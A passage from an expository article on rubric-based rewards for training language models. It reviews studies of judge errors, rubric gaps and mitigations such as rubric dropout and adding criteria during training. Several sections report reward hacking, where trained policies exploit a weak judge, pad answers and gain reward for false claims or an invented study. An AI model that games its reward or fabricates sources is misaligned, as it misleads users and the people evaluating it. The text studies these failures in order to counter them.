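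Some relevant features are still missing. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions from their data partly because text encoders are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. A large reward model may do better, but only if it can work out the correct answer while processing the text. When it can't, length and style get some of the weight that correctness should have, so a missing feature can also make the weights on other features wrong.

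Developers can test whether h contains a feature such as correctness by freezing h and fitting a separate linear function to predict correctness from it, as Wang and colleagues did with ratings of correctness. If the function works on new answers of many lengths and styles, h contains the feature, and training on comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones should help to correct the reward model's weights. If the function fails, new weights on the same h are unlikely to help, and the developer has to fine-tune h, use a more capable model or supply the missing information, for example by running the code in an answer.

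## Rubrics as hand-written features

Developers who don't know what a reward model's unnamed features measure can write the features down themselves. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight:

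r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise. This is a linear reward over features that someone chose in advance. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers use such rewards for open-ended tasks that no program can check, and to supplement automatic checks of final answers.

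Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the rubric has four criteria:

- The answer says correctly whether the combination is safe (weight 5).
- It explains why (weight 3).
- It says when to see a doctor (weight 1).
- It uses plain language (weight 1).

One answer meets all four criteria but supports its explanation with a study that does not exist. It scores 10/10 = 1.0. An honest answer that leaves out the explanation scores 7/10 = 0.7. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, but training will favour the answer with the invented study because no criterion requires sources to be real.

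The developer can fix this by adding one criterion, "every source the answer cites exists." With a weight of 4, the first answer's score falls to 10/14, or about 0.71, and the honest answer's rises to 11/14, or about 0.79. Any weight above 3 would put the honest answer first.

### Features in ordinary language

A criterion needs only a sentence that the judge can understand, whereas a robot's designer needs a formula or a trained network for each feature, and sometimes a new sensor. A criterion can apply to a single prompt, so nobody has to find one short list that covers every situation. It can also express an interaction, such as "if the patient is pregnant, the answer advises against the medicine", just as the product feature "coffee over the laptop" does.

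Whoever writes a rubric usually sets its weights too, instead of fitting them to people's choices. A missing criterion therefore doesn't distort the other weights, as a feature missing from a robot's reward model can, but it still does harm during optimisation.

Rubrics therefore make it much easier to add a missing feature, but someone still has to notice that it is missing, and the judge must be able to measure it. A judge that cannot look up studies may have no way to tell a real study from an invented one.

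### A weighted sum or one overall judgement

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, each from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. For a question about treating severe acidosis, for example, one criterion required the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

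The models that wrote the rubrics labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They compared two ways of using the rubrics. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion and a program calculated the weighted sum. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10. The training algorithm sampled 16 answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

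The implicit version did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

A further experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

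| Basis of the judge's overall rating in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The generated rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model that wrote them had a reference answer. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than using the reference answer directly.

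Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle. An overall judgement can treat one serious failure as decisive, which a sum cannot do. It can also respond to faults the rubric leaves out, such as the invented study. The comparison doesn't show which of these advantages mattered more. Choosing better weights may not solve the problem, because in another test the model scored 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them.

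GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the HealthBench answers in the main comparison. If the model had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its HealthBench score would have risen too. The multiple-choice results do not have this problem.

### Errors of the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in score had to come from the judging.

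Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim.

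In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested for such errors more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask for the patient's location, and the judge gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

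Their remedy gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and has support for that content, and uses the lowest. It also revises vague wording and caps the whole reward according to how well the evidence supports the answer's claims. The cap could penalise an invented study even if no criterion mentions sources, but only because its designers anticipated unsupported claims. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6 to 20.4 percentage points over training with an ordinary judge.

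A policy trained against a fixed rubric also has a long time to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a model's medical answers throughout training with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. To make the reward harder to exploit, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every step. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout cannot help with a criterion nobody wrote, because every random subset lacks it too.

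### Gaps in the list

A better judge does not fill the gaps in a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with those of the model before training. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

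| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than to list every way it could go wrong. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

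This evidence is correlational, and the judges were all language models. The prompt for judging without rubrics also included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate conciseness, so the result depends partly on them. The same model's HealthBench score rose from about 21% to 32%, which suggests that one rubric-based test can miss damage done by training on another.

### What a sum lets a policy trade away

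Even a complete list can give bad incentives if the reward only adds up its criteria. In the medicine example, an answer that is wrong about whether the combination is safe still scores 0.5 if it meets the other three. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this harm by varying how the reward combines criteria while keeping their wording fixed. Its medical experiments trained Qwen3-4B and measured coverage, the score on detailed HealthBench criteria, and appropriateness, the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

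| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and an overall score recovered slightly more. Changing the weights or shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. This supports the suspicion that the fixed sum was a larger problem than the particular weights. Appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue but rose in writing.

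The weighted sum cannot fully explain the decline, because a model trained on one overall score still ended 17 points below the untrained model. Some of the remaining decline may come from faults that the criteria don't cover. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the weighted sum. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test barely changed the reward (+0.3 points), because no criterion penalized it. They then rewrote each group of criteria as a single description with a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something specific and harmful. With these clauses, adding the test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. The clauses are also hand-written features, and they cover only the harms that their author anticipated.

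### Adding criteria during training

A policy's own answers can show what a rubric lacks. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use them to extend each rubric before every update:

1. Sample eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
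2. Show another language model one answer from each source and the existing rubric, and ask for new criteria based on differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. Repeat this for all eight pairs, remove duplicates, and add the remaining criteria, usually about eight, to the original rubric.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer revises a proxy in theory in much the same way. Rezaei and colleagues prove a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect an update:

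‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

The left side is the distance between the update from the true reward and the update from the rubric. On the right, the square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the weights of the missing criteria. A missing criterion with a large weight can therefore cause a larger error in the update. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum and that the listed criteria have the right weights. Adding an irrelevant or badly weighted criterion could make the update worse.

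The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with rubrics written by people. The table shows how often its answers won on two benchmarks that use language models as judges. The middle column adjusts for the tendency of longer answers to win:

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
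| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, using the model before training | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, using the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Criteria drawn from pairs helped more than the alternatives, but their gain over the human-written rubric on AlpacaEval shrank from about 8 points to about 3 after adjusting for length. Some of the new criteria favored evidence or discouraged answers that list too much, which addressed the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues later measured.

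The method can miss a fault that both answers share. If both cite an invented study, there may be no difference to turn into a criterion. A model that cannot check sources may also fail to detect an invented study cited in only one answer. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the model that writes new criteria more information, including several answers and the documents found while searching for them. The model writes positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for undesirable behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores. To limit computation, the system keeps only the new criteria that best separate the current answers. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but this gain also reflects separate rewards for format, searching and citations.

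Other systems repair rubrics at different times. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects before training starts. *AMARIS* (2026) prompts a language model to rewrite the rubric when a report on recent answers shows exploitation, and to add a stronger penalty if the same trick has appeared before.

People's comparisons can also reveal a missing criterion that nobody has named. Suppose a reader prefers the honest answer about the two medicines to the one with the invented study. The dishonest answer meets every criterion that the honest one does, and also the one for explaining, so only a negative weight on explaining could account for the choice. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses a related check to test whether any positive weights agree with an evaluator's comparisons. Such a conflict could come from a missing criterion, an interaction between criteria or a careless choice, so a developer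 would still have to ask the reader why they preferred the honest answer.
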